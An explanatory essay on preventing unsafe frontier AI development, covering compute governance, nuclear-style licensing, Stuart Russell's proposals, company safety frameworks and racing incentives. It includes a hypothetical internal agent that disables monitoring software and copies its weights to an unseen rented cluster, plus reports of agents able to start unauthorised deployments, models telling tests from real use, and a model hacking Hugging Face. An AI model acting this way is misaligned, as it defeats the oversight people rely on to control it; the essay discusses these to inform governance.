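# Enforceable ways to prevent the development of unsafe AI, and why they are lacking

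## What it takes to stop an unsafe AI system from being built

Preventing the development of unsafe AI means stopping a dangerous system from being built, whether or not its developers agree. Governments and companies have so far mostly relied instead on published promises, reporting duties, fines, and lawsuits. Most of these take effect only after a company has built its system, and some only after the system has hurt someone. Stronger measures have to act at a particular point in a system's development.

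The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A single model can write prose and code and answer scientific questions. With the right software, it can also work through long tasks on its own, and engineers call a model used this way an agent.

### From chips to release

Developing a frontier model requires high-end AI chips, and a few factories make virtually all of them. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) regards this concentration as an asset worth protecting. Companies install the chips in data centres, and large data centres are easy to notice. The largest one ranked by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, can draw about 1,037 megawatts (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026), while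 the city of San Diego averages about 800. Developers can rent computing instead of owning the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

The developer next trains the model, which is a very large network of connected nodes. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The developer feeds the network huge quantities of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In a shorter second stage, the developer refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers.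 The result is a file of weights. For the biggest models that anyone may download, the file is about one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI puts the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Laws use training compute as a rough measure of a model's power because a developer can estimate it before a run starts, when there is no model yet to test. Rules based on training compute can also leave nearly all other developers unaffected. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year.

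However, a fixed compute limit becomes outdated as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a limit set today would in two years allow a model as capable as one that now needs nine times the limit. At the highest rate, it would allow a model as capable as one that now needs 3,600 times the limit.

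Once a company has a model's weights, it usually uses the model internally before releasing it. It can then release the model by letting customers send requests to it while the weights stay on servers the company controls, so the company can still cut off access. Or it can publish the weights (an "open-weight" release), after which no one can recall them.

Each of these stages offers a place to intervene. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists dozens of measures, including inspecting chip factories, tracking where chips go, monitoring what data centres compute, guarding model weights against theft and limiting their open release. *Beyond Training* (2026) also describes proposals to make cloud providers check who their customers are, keep records and help enforce the rules.

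Stopping an unsafe AI system gets much harder once it has been trained. According to Barnett, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of a few, so a government trying to stop its use would have to monitor small clusters as well as giant ones. A developer also can't prove that it has deleted a model, because ordinary training scatters copies across many chips and saves more along the way. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. These difficulties are the main technical reason for wanting to prevent development and not only release.

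### What "unsafe" can mean

People who want to ban unsafe AI disagree about what to ban, and this affects what a rule has to do.

One worry is that a model could help someone make a weapon capable of killing large numbers of people. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. This kind of harm involves a person asking the model for help, so a rule can set a capability threshold. It can require developers to test for the dangerous ability and, if the model has it, to add filters, restrict access and strongly protect the weights. The developer may still keep the model and even sell it. Such a rule depends heavily on keeping the weights secure, since anyone who has them can remove the safeguards.

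A second risk, loss of control, can arise without a malicious user. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Vetting customers doesn't prevent this, because the danger can begin on the developer's own machines. The rule therefore has to cover training and internal use, and it tends to be a red line, a ban on a defined behaviour or capability such as a system copying itself without permission. Testing for these is hard because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that systems could not yet pose a risk of loss of control. However, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that agents inside four leading companies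 could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments, though not ones robust against serious attempts to shut them down.

"Unsafe" can also mean "not shown to be safe". A rule based on this definition would require prior approval, with the developer having to prove that its model is safe before proceeding, rather than officials having to prove that it is dangerous. This is the most protective of the three approaches and the hardest to write, because there is no agreed method for proving safety. Results on tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". A regulator might approve nothing for years if it applied the standard literally, or end up approving models for having the right paperwork if it relaxed the standard.

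### Harm before release

The same rule can be enforced by penalizing violations or by preventing them. A fine deters a company by reducing what it expects to gain from breaking the rule. That is often enough for ordinary products, and it lets firms build without asking permission. But it depends on someone tracing the harm to its source and on the source being able to pay. Neither is a safe assumption if the harm is a pandemic, or if unknown people already have copies of the model.

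Rules that apply at release have a different weakness, because they do not cover what a company does with a model before then. Suppose a company finishes training a model in March and plans to sell access to it in September. The law requires a safety test before release, and the company has booked one for August. From April, its engineers speed up their own research with a version that does not refuse harmful requests, and they let it edit code and start jobs on the company's chips. In May, someone asks it to finish a backlog of experiments by Monday. The agent finds that the monitoring software is slowing the queue and turns the software off. Then, to get more chips, it copies the weights to a rented cluster that the security team cannot see. In June, a thief breaks into that cluster and takes the copy. Whatever the result of the August test, the thief has the model, and the company has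 not broken the release rule because it has not released anything.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that frontier companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and that internal systems can get permissions no customer would, including the ability to launch training runs. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* names three routes to harm before release: theft of the weights, misuse by staff, and agents pursuing goals nobody gave them. It adds that training is harder to undo than use. A company can stop running a model overnight, but somebody can steal the weights for as long as they exist.

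Outsiders would probably not hear about what went wrong at the invented company that spring, because a system used only internally doesn't attract the complaints, press coverage and research attention that a product on sale does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats the shortage of information about internal use as a governance problem in its own right. Release rules are still useful, and METR itself thinks testing before release prevents many harms, including criminal use by customers. But these rules come too late to prevent theft or misbehaviour inside the company.

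### Four conditions, and a nuclear power station

For a rule to prevent the building of an unsafe system, four things have to be true.

1. The rule is precise enough to apply. A developer and an inspector looking at the same model should reach the same answer.
2. Someone can detect a breach before it does harm.
3. Some authority can stop the work itself, and not merely charge for it afterwards.
4. The rule reaches those who are unwilling to comply.

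Meeting only three of these requirements is not enough. A ban on very large training runs might be clear, easy to monitor and backed by the courts, but still fail to stop a developer who moves abroad.

Nuclear power is one of the industries with which the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares AI, and the US rules for licensing nuclear power stations come close to meeting all four. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, has to approve a plant before anyone builds or operates it. The burden of showing that the plant is safe falls on the applicant. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the company must submit a safety analysis covering the design, the site, a range of hypothetical accidents and the features that would prevent them or limit their effects. NRC staff check the analysis against written regulations.

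Under the combined licence, which the NRC created in 1989, a company that gets permission to build a plant also gets a list of inspections, tests and analyses it must carry out and the results that count as a pass. The finished plant may operate only after the NRC verifies that the company has done the tests and met the criteria. Oversight continues for the life of the plant, and Kwon and Casper note that NRC inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data.

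A company cannot build a nuclear plant without a licence, and it cannot run the finished plant if the plant fails to meet its criteria, however much the company has spent. According to an older NRC brochure, about 100 plants began the licensing process but never completed it. The brochure gives only "various reasons", so the figure is not a count of refusals, but it does show that starting an application does not guarantee a licence.

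NRC licensing of nuclear power stations largely meets the four conditions. The licence defines what counts as a pass. A power station is large and takes years to build, so there is little practical risk of someone building one in secret. The NRC can refuse permission, and a private company in the United States cannot get around that refusal.

The pace of prior approval can also change. Power Magazine reported that an executive order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to decide on new-reactor licences, and the agency has since been rewriting its procedures. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that, as one result, disputes that used to take years should now end in about one year, with no change to the standards an applicant must meet. A broader overhaul that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would also loosen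 some of the licensing rules, but companies would still need prior approval.

The approach used for nuclear reactors suits AI poorly in some respects. Engineers know what a reactor's safety case should contain, but they are still working that out for frontier models. A reactor's design also stays fixed during inspection, whereas developers can continually retrain a model in internal use and change what it is connected to, which leaves no natural point for a check. Unlike a power station, a model can also be copied onto a drive.

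*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that frontier-scale data centres are too large and power-hungry to hide from satellites and grid monitoring, but that newer methods could spread a training run across many smaller sites. Satellite images also don't show whether a data centre is being used to develop models or to serve users. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training, and the other half to serving users.

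### Who has to be stopped

How much enforcement a rule needs depends on the developers it applies to. Some are willing to comply and need little more than a clear rule. They may even act before one exists. The four companies in METR's 2026 assessment, for example, took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

Other developers would hold back if their rivals did. Such a company may believe that everyone is going too fast but carry on because stopping alone would lose it the lead and change little else. It might need little coercion if a rule bound all its competitors and monitoring was good enough to assure each company that the others were complying. Developers can also shift between these two groups as competition intensifies.

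A rule on paper does not slow down a developer that will not comply, which can hide its work, move, buy smuggled chips or start from stolen weights. Physically denying it chips, power or access to a data centre might. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests selling the newest chips only to developers who accept oversight, which would discourage refusal. The idea works only as long as dangerous models need scarce hardware. *Beyond Training* cites a counter-argument that capable open-weight models have already made such chokepoints partly obsolete, since people can run these models without going through a few big cloud companies.

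States are the hardest to stop because they do the enforcing. A government can license everyone else and exempt itself, even for nuclear reactors. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path* notes that the US energy and war departments may authorise certain reactors outside NRC licensing, for purposes that include national security. With AI, Barnett expects that governments may stockpile chips ahead of a ban or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Like the hesitant company, a state that slows down alone also risks falling behind. No regulator can order a major power to stop, but other states can try to stop it through inspections both sides accept, economic pressure or, at the extreme, force.

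## Stuart Russell's argument that nothing binds those who will not comply

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, thinks governments should make AI companies prove that their systems are safe before anyone uses them. But he thinks this rule would not be enough, because it works only on people who obey it and nobody can police copies of a program. He concludes that some of the controls must be built into computer chips, which very few companies can make.

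Russell made this argument to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, in written evidence published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). A year later he gave AI safety researchers a sharper version in a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024).

### Proof before sale

Russell's argument starts from existing regulation, which requires makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors to show that a product meets stated safety criteria before they sell or operate it. If a maker can't show this, it can't sell or operate the product, and Russell told the senators "so be it". He said that far more rules apply to sandwiches than to AI.

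Russell complains that AI developers escape the duty to make confident statements about safety by pleading that they can't meet it. In his 2024 talk, he summed up their position as a warning that if the law demands such statements, American companies will be unable to comply and China will take over the world. He replied that the companies caused this difficulty themselves by choosing a technology about which nobody can make confident statements.

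He illustrated this with an invented history of aviation. Instead of improving on the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the industry breeds larger and larger birds, until some have wingspans of 150 to 200 feet and can carry passengers. The breeders ask the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify the birds. The FAA refuses because in every test the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. The breeders then lobby Congress to get rid of the FAA's rules, although the safety standard is reasonable and the problem is their choice of technology.

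Russell therefore objects to the phrase "making AI safe", because it suggests that engineers receive a finished system they don't understand and then have to make it safe. He compared this to finding an alien spaceship and having to make its contents harmless. He would rather engineers made safe AI, meaning systems whose parts they understand well enough to analyse the whole, as they do with a power station. Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes Russell's goal as AI whose actions people can bound and control with mathematical guarantees.

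Research by Russell's group on the board game Go helps explain his distrust of taming. The best Go programs had ratings more than 1,000 points above the strongest human player. The researchers found a weakness that years of excellent results had not exposed. An average player could beat these programs with an unusual but legal style of play that would not have troubled a human opponent.

Russell went further in the talk, saying that developers who built safe AI properly wouldn't need to test it at all. That seems too strong, since aircraft makers understand their designs and still test them. He also conceded that the machines he studies, which are uncertain about what people want and so defer to them, were still some distance from replacing ChatGPT.

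### Red lines

A law can't simply demand proof that a system is "safe", because the word has no exact meaning for a general-purpose model. Russell admitted in 2023 that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence, or how to identify the earlier systems from which they might develop. He made much the same point to the German newspaper Handelsblatt in January 2026 (*„Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden“*), saying that safety is fairly easy to define for an aircraft but hard to define for AI.

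Russell's solution to the problem is to choose a few obviously unacceptable behaviours and make the developer show that its system won't engage in them. His examples in 2024 were copying itself without permission, breaking into other computer systems and advising terrorists on how to build biological weapons. He wants each of these red lines to be clear enough for software to detect a violation automatically, and easy to defend in public because he expects the companies to spend heavily on lobbying against them. As a backup, the system might carry a detector that nobody can remove and an off switch in case of a violation.

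In 2023 Russell was less definite about timing. He asked for basic requirements that every system must meet before deployment, but the penalty he described was removing a system from the market after it had misbehaved, possibly with a fine. By 2024 he wanted the proof before deployment. The change matters most for a system that copies itself, because taking the original off the market does not remove the copies.

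Red lines are a minimum, and Russell told the Senate that a system could satisfy his basic requirements and still do harm. A developer might also be unable to prove that its system stays within these limits. Russell's answer, given at a press briefing in September 2025 and reported by The Verge Today, was that companies can comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that matches or exceeds people at every relevant task.

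### Copies that nobody can recall

The argument so far assumes that developers follow the rules. At the end of his testimony, Russell acknowledged that none of his proposals dealt with people who deliberately deploy a dangerous system for their own ends. He called policing the spread of software "essentially impossible".

A drug company can recall a bad batch because the batch is finite and the company knows which pharmacies received it. Copying a file of weights costs almost nothing, and whoever makes a copy can pass it on anonymously and across borders. Anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model without the developer's servers, so the developer can't cut off access, correct a fault or see what the model is doing. A court could order a website to take the file down, but it couldn't find everyone who had already downloaded it.

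This is a problem for one of Russell's own proposals. He asked that providers include a mechanism for shutting down a system and any copies of it, and that they use it if, for example, the system starts to replicate. The mechanism works only on copies that still contain it, and someone who wants to keep a dangerous model running has a strong reason to remove it.

Open-weight releases make the problem worse because they give the model to everyone, including people who could never have trained it. In November 2026, Russell told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that within a year these models could pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). He said users could remove the safeguards and get help with biological weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part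 2* that a bill can't both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks.

Chips can't be copied the way software can, and a factory for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars. Russell proposes chips that run software only if it comes with a proof of safety. He wants the check in the chip as well as at large data centres because a stolen or downloaded model can run on a small cluster.

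### The argument in 2026

Russell now puts more of the blame on governments. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said it was a total dereliction of duty to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

A month earlier he had answered questions from members of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he heads. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a third-party summary of the session, reports that he made the case for hardware in much the same terms as before and also argued for making companies liable for harm. He remarked that the companies' excuse, that they don't know how to comply with any limit on risk, "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations".

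In September 2026 Russell responded to a letter in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that leading developers slow down together. Amodei compared this to the safety car in Formula 1, which makes every driver reduce speed without ending the race. Russell objected that slowing down gives time for safety work but doesn't ensure that anyone finishes it. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), he said that a new aircraft enters service only when it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He compared the alternative to Boeing launching a new aircraft every year and hoping to complete the tests in time. But he noticed that Amodei also called for models to hold safety certificates once they reach certain capabilities, and he thought this came close to his own red lines.

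### How large the gap in risk is

Russell uses numbers to show how far AI falls short of the standards in other industries. The New World's *Germansplaining* reports the version he gave at a conference in Munich in January 2026. Society accepts a one-in-a-million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown, he said, and it might accept a one-in-100-million chance that AI causes human extinction. Some AI chief executives put the chance of extinction closer to one in ten. Russell said the industry was off by a factor of 10 million.

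The comparison mixes two kinds of number. Russell's limit is a risk per year, as he made explicit in September. The executives seem to be estimating the total risk from building AGI, with no period attached. Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, quotes Russell in July 2026 as saying that their estimates run from 10% to 50%. To compare like with like, the total has to cover some number of years. If the risk is the same every year, a total risk P over n years means an annual risk of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). Dividing that by one in 100 million gives the size of the gap:

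| Total risk of extinction | All in one year | Spread over 10 years | Spread over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 million times the limit | 1.0 million times | 105,000 times |
| 20% | 20 million times | 2.2 million times | 223,000 times |
| 50% | 50 million times | 6.7 million times | 691,000 times |

The correction greatly reduces Russell's headline figure but does little to weaken his point, because even the smallest gap in the table is a factor of about 100,000.

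His limit is not especially strict either. A one-in-100-million chance each year of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive amounts to an expected 80 deaths a year, not counting the loss of all future generations. The limit is only 100 times stricter than the limit he cites for a nuclear meltdown, although extinction would be far more than 100 times worse.

The weak part of the calculation is the executives' odds, which are opinions, not measurements. Researchers have given similar odds. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Other experts reject the view of AI behind such estimates. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan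 and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as something akin to a separate species. A reader who agrees with them has little reason to accept a figure of 10%. But Russell's limit is so low that even a risk of one in 100,000 a year, which most people would call negligible, would be 1,000 times too high.

### Whether anyone can police software

Russell's claim about software is much stronger for copying a model than for making one, because making a frontier model currently takes data centres that are hard to hide. Russell relied on this when he asked the Senate to license AI providers and to register hardware and possibly large training runs. He thought the burden would be bearable, since roughly 50,000 new restaurants open in America every year even though each needs about ten permits.

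A terrorist group therefore can't secretly train a frontier model and has to steal or download one. A cheaper remedy than redesigning the world's chips might be to forbid the few companies that can train such models from publishing dangerous weights, and to make them guard the weights properly. If this worked perfectly, there would be no uncontrolled copies to police.

It would have to work everywhere, though. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models and that researchers think this is narrowing its gap with the United States. An American ban on publishing weights would not stop Americans from downloading Chinese models. More organisations will also be able to train a dangerous model as better methods reduce the computing required. Russell's case for chips is therefore strongest if governments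 can't bind every capable developer, and whether they can is more a question of international politics than of software. Chips have a similar coverage problem, since people can keep using the ones they bought before any lock existed.

### Whether the comparison with aviation holds

Nobody could confirm Russell's limit on extinction risk by running a system and waiting to see if it fails. Under the usual statistical rule, an observer would need about 300 million years of operation without a failure, added up across many identical systems, to be 95% confident that the annual risk was below one in 100 million. Aircraft engineers instead calculate the risk for a whole aircraft from what they know about how often individual parts fail and how the parts work together.

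No one can do that calculation for a large language model. The summary of Russell's January session acknowledges that quantitative risk assessment is impossible while researchers don't understand how the models work, and that malicious users, unlike earthquakes, search for weaknesses. The comparison with aviation supports putting the burden of proof on the developer but doesn't provide a test the developer could pass.

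Applied today, Russell's standard would amount to a moratorium on models built in the current way, and it seems fairer to judge it as one. The cost could be enormous, since Russell himself told the Senate that AGI might be worth about $14 quadrillion. He described that value as a magnet that pulls harder as developers get closer, so they would also have an enormous incentive to evade a moratorium.

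Red lines are easier to apply, but some are easier than others. Monitoring software can look for a system copying itself, because that is a definite action on a computer. Whether a model has advised a terrorist is harder to tell, because it depends partly on who was asking. The same account of how a virus spreads could help a vaccine laboratory. Developers cannot yet prove in advance that a model will never cross either line, whatever anyone types into it. Until they can, Russell's proposal would have to rely mostly on his detector and off switch instead of the proof he wanted.

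Aviation also shows that certification can fail. Russell cites the Boeing 737 Max, which he accuses Boeing of rushing to market by getting around the certification process. Two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators could then ground the planes while Boeing corrected the fault, because they knew where all of them were. They could not do the same after a comparable mistake with an open-weight model, because they would not know where all the copies were.

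### Outlaws and racing companies

People who would ignore any law are a real concern. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, frontier developers and government AI institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack using AI as credible. For now, though, such people depend on models that others have trained.

Gardels recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Breaking into other computer systems is one of the behaviours Russell wants to prohibit, and the model's developer was among the best-known companies in the world. Russell believes that the heads of such companies would like to stop but can't do so alone. Fortune reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow down automated AI development.

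The racing company is the more immediate danger for loss of control, because it has the most capable systems and is under pressure to keep improving them. For biological weapons, the outlaw could quickly become the more immediate danger. If Russell's forecast of November 2026 is right, the outlaw only has to wait for the next good open-weight release, which a company in the race may well publish.

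Russell wants to deal with both developers who would obey the law and those who would not, but the two call for different measures. A company with offices, staff and shareholders would probably obey a licensing law, so that part of his programme needs a government willing to pass one, but no new kind of chip. InternetUA reported that in September 2026 President Donald Trump opposed tighter AI regulation, dismissed fears of catastrophe as fake and said that legal limits would help China. Russell had already called the argument about China misplaced in January, saying that China may have the strictest AI regulation in the world.

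## Company promises to stop

The United States has no law that makes AI companies prove their systems safe, so little besides a company's own promises keeps it from building a dangerous model. Since 2023, the leading developers have made several promises, often only to test their models or report on them, but in a few cases to stop developing them.

### From testing to pausing

In July 2023, seven companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The one closest to a restraint on dangerous models was to carry out "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release". The commitments did not specify which test results would count as a failure or what a company would do after one, so a company could release a model despite alarming results and still keep its promise.

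No agency was responsible for holding the companies to the list of promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive consumers, so it might have had a case against a firm that publicly promised tests and then skipped them. But that case would have come after the release, too late to stop the training run.

That September, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went further than the White House list by covering development. The policy sorted models into levels of danger, set safety measures for each level, and required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than it could put those measures in place. It also required testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and at least every three months, even in the middle of a training run.

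At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set limits on the risks they would accept and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks within those limits. But each company would set its own limits and judge whether it had crossed them, and the governments that hosted the summit had no power to enforce the agreement.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

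A company carries out the Seoul promise through a document usually called a frontier safety framework. Developers use these frameworks to name in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without enough safeguards, according to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. An example is helping people with a basic technical background make and use a biological weapon. To test for this capability, a company can ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often they succeed.

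Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes risk evaluation, which is knowing how dangerous the next step is, from capability restraint, which is being able to hold back when safety requires it. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. A good framework would make restraint follow from evaluation, so that a bad enough test result leads to a pause unless the company can supply stronger safeguards.

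*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion.

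| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The right-hand column shows that a company could score three times the median by adopting only commitments that competitors had already written down, though companies often say that stronger commitments are premature. The gap is widest in governance, where little new science is needed. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit.

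Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. For loss of control, the frameworks mostly described research the companies hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply.

The wording on pausing was also weak. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing or would do so "as appropriate", and they often left unclear who would make the final decision. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep that promise by discussing one briefly and then continuing to train.

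The benchmark is demanding for such a young industry, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They also scored documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. But to an outsider, the document is the company's promise, and if its wording allows any decision, nobody can show that the company broke it. This problem remains even where laws now make frameworks compulsory.

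### Anthropic withdraws its promise

About two months after that study, Anthropic, which had the highest score, dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Under the new version of its policy, published in February 2026, the company will "delay" development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular risk reports.

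Anthropic's reason was that stopping unilaterally would not make the world safer. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". On this view, a careful developer that pauses falls behind the frontier, loses much of its ability to study the newest models and influence how others build them, and leaves less careful developers to set the pace of development.

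Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, worried in the same article that without fixed thresholds, danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that triggers an alarm. Zvi Mowshowitz made a related complaint in *Claude Opus 4.6*, about the model Anthropic released that month. He agreed with the decision to release it but thought the process behind it was breaking down and could not be relied on for a later, stronger model.

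Kaplan may well be right about the effect of one company stopping, but his argument applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic also had competitors. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that disadvantage became real. The new condition is also much harder to meet, because in a close race several companies may believe that someone else is ahead, and then none of them has to delay.

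Outsiders get the risk reports in return, although they cannot check everything in them. METR reviewed the first report's section on AI speeding up AI research, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. Yet METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

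The change also shows how little a company's own policy binds it. Anthropic had written the policy, so it could rewrite its promise rather than break it. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification.

### Two voluntary schemes from Washington

The Trump administration has added two voluntary arrangements. The first is a federal framework in an executive order of 2 June 2026. An executive order directs federal agencies, and a company that stays out of the framework breaks no rule that an agency or court could enforce.

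The second is an accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed and that the terms include internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the audits will be independent and that the companies also agreed to guard against AI systems accessing computers they should not.

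Independent audits improve on the 2023 commitments, since an auditor might find a breach before it does harm. But the accord "does not create legally binding rules" (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). If an auditor reported something alarming to the company's board, the board could still decide to carry on. Trump also plans a 10-person body to oversee AI safety, but it could stop a model against its maker's wishes only if a law gave it that power. Opponents blocked a Senate bill on AI at about the same time.

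Trump used the occasion to back a rapid expansion of data centres, so the companies that promised to be careful were also encouraged to speed up. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### Why a company races when it would rather not

Even honest companies that care about the danger can abandon promises like these. A simple game shows why. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race, and neither can control the other's choice. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, with A's number first.

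| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose company A expects company B to pause. A gets 3 if it pauses too and 4 if it races, so it should race. If A expects B to race, it gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing, so it should still race. B is in the same position. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause doesn't change these numbers, so a company that has made one still gains by racing.

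A penalty changes the payoffs. If a company that races can expect to lose an amount E, its payoff from racing is 4 − E when the other company pauses and 1 − E when the other company also races. Pausing is better in both cases once E is greater than 1.

The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the penalty. To deter a violation, the expected penalty has to exceed 1, the whole payoff from racing alone. If inspectors catch a quarter of violations, the penalty therefore has to be more than 4. If they catch 10%, it has to be more than 10, and if they catch all of them, anything over 1 is enough. Better inspection allows smaller penalties, but some penalty is still needed, because without one the expected penalty is zero even if every violation is caught.

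Bad publicity can serve as a kind of penalty. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. To deter a company, the damage to its reputation would have to outweigh the lead it gains by racing, and that damage is probably smaller when a company changes its policy openly than when it is caught cheating.

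Fear of a catastrophe may not be enough to make a company pause. A catastrophe would hurt both companies whoever caused it, so a company that pauses escapes only the risk it would have added itself. Suppose a catastrophe would lower each company's payoff by 20, and each company that races adds four percentage points to the chance of one. Each racing company then lowers both companies' payoffs by 0.8 on average. If B pauses, A now gets 3.2 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets −0.6 by racing and −0.8 by pausing. A still does better by racing either way, even though two racing companies now end up worse off than if neither had ever started.

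Russell says chief executives tell him something close to this. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes him as saying that nearly all the leading chief executives admit to an enormous risk to humanity and privately say "I wish I could stop". One told him that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because governments would then regulate. These are second-hand reports of private conversations, and the only person Russell named was Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has said it in public. Executives might also find it convenient to blame competitors. Still, someone in A's position would say much the same, and would welcome a penalty that applied to both companies.

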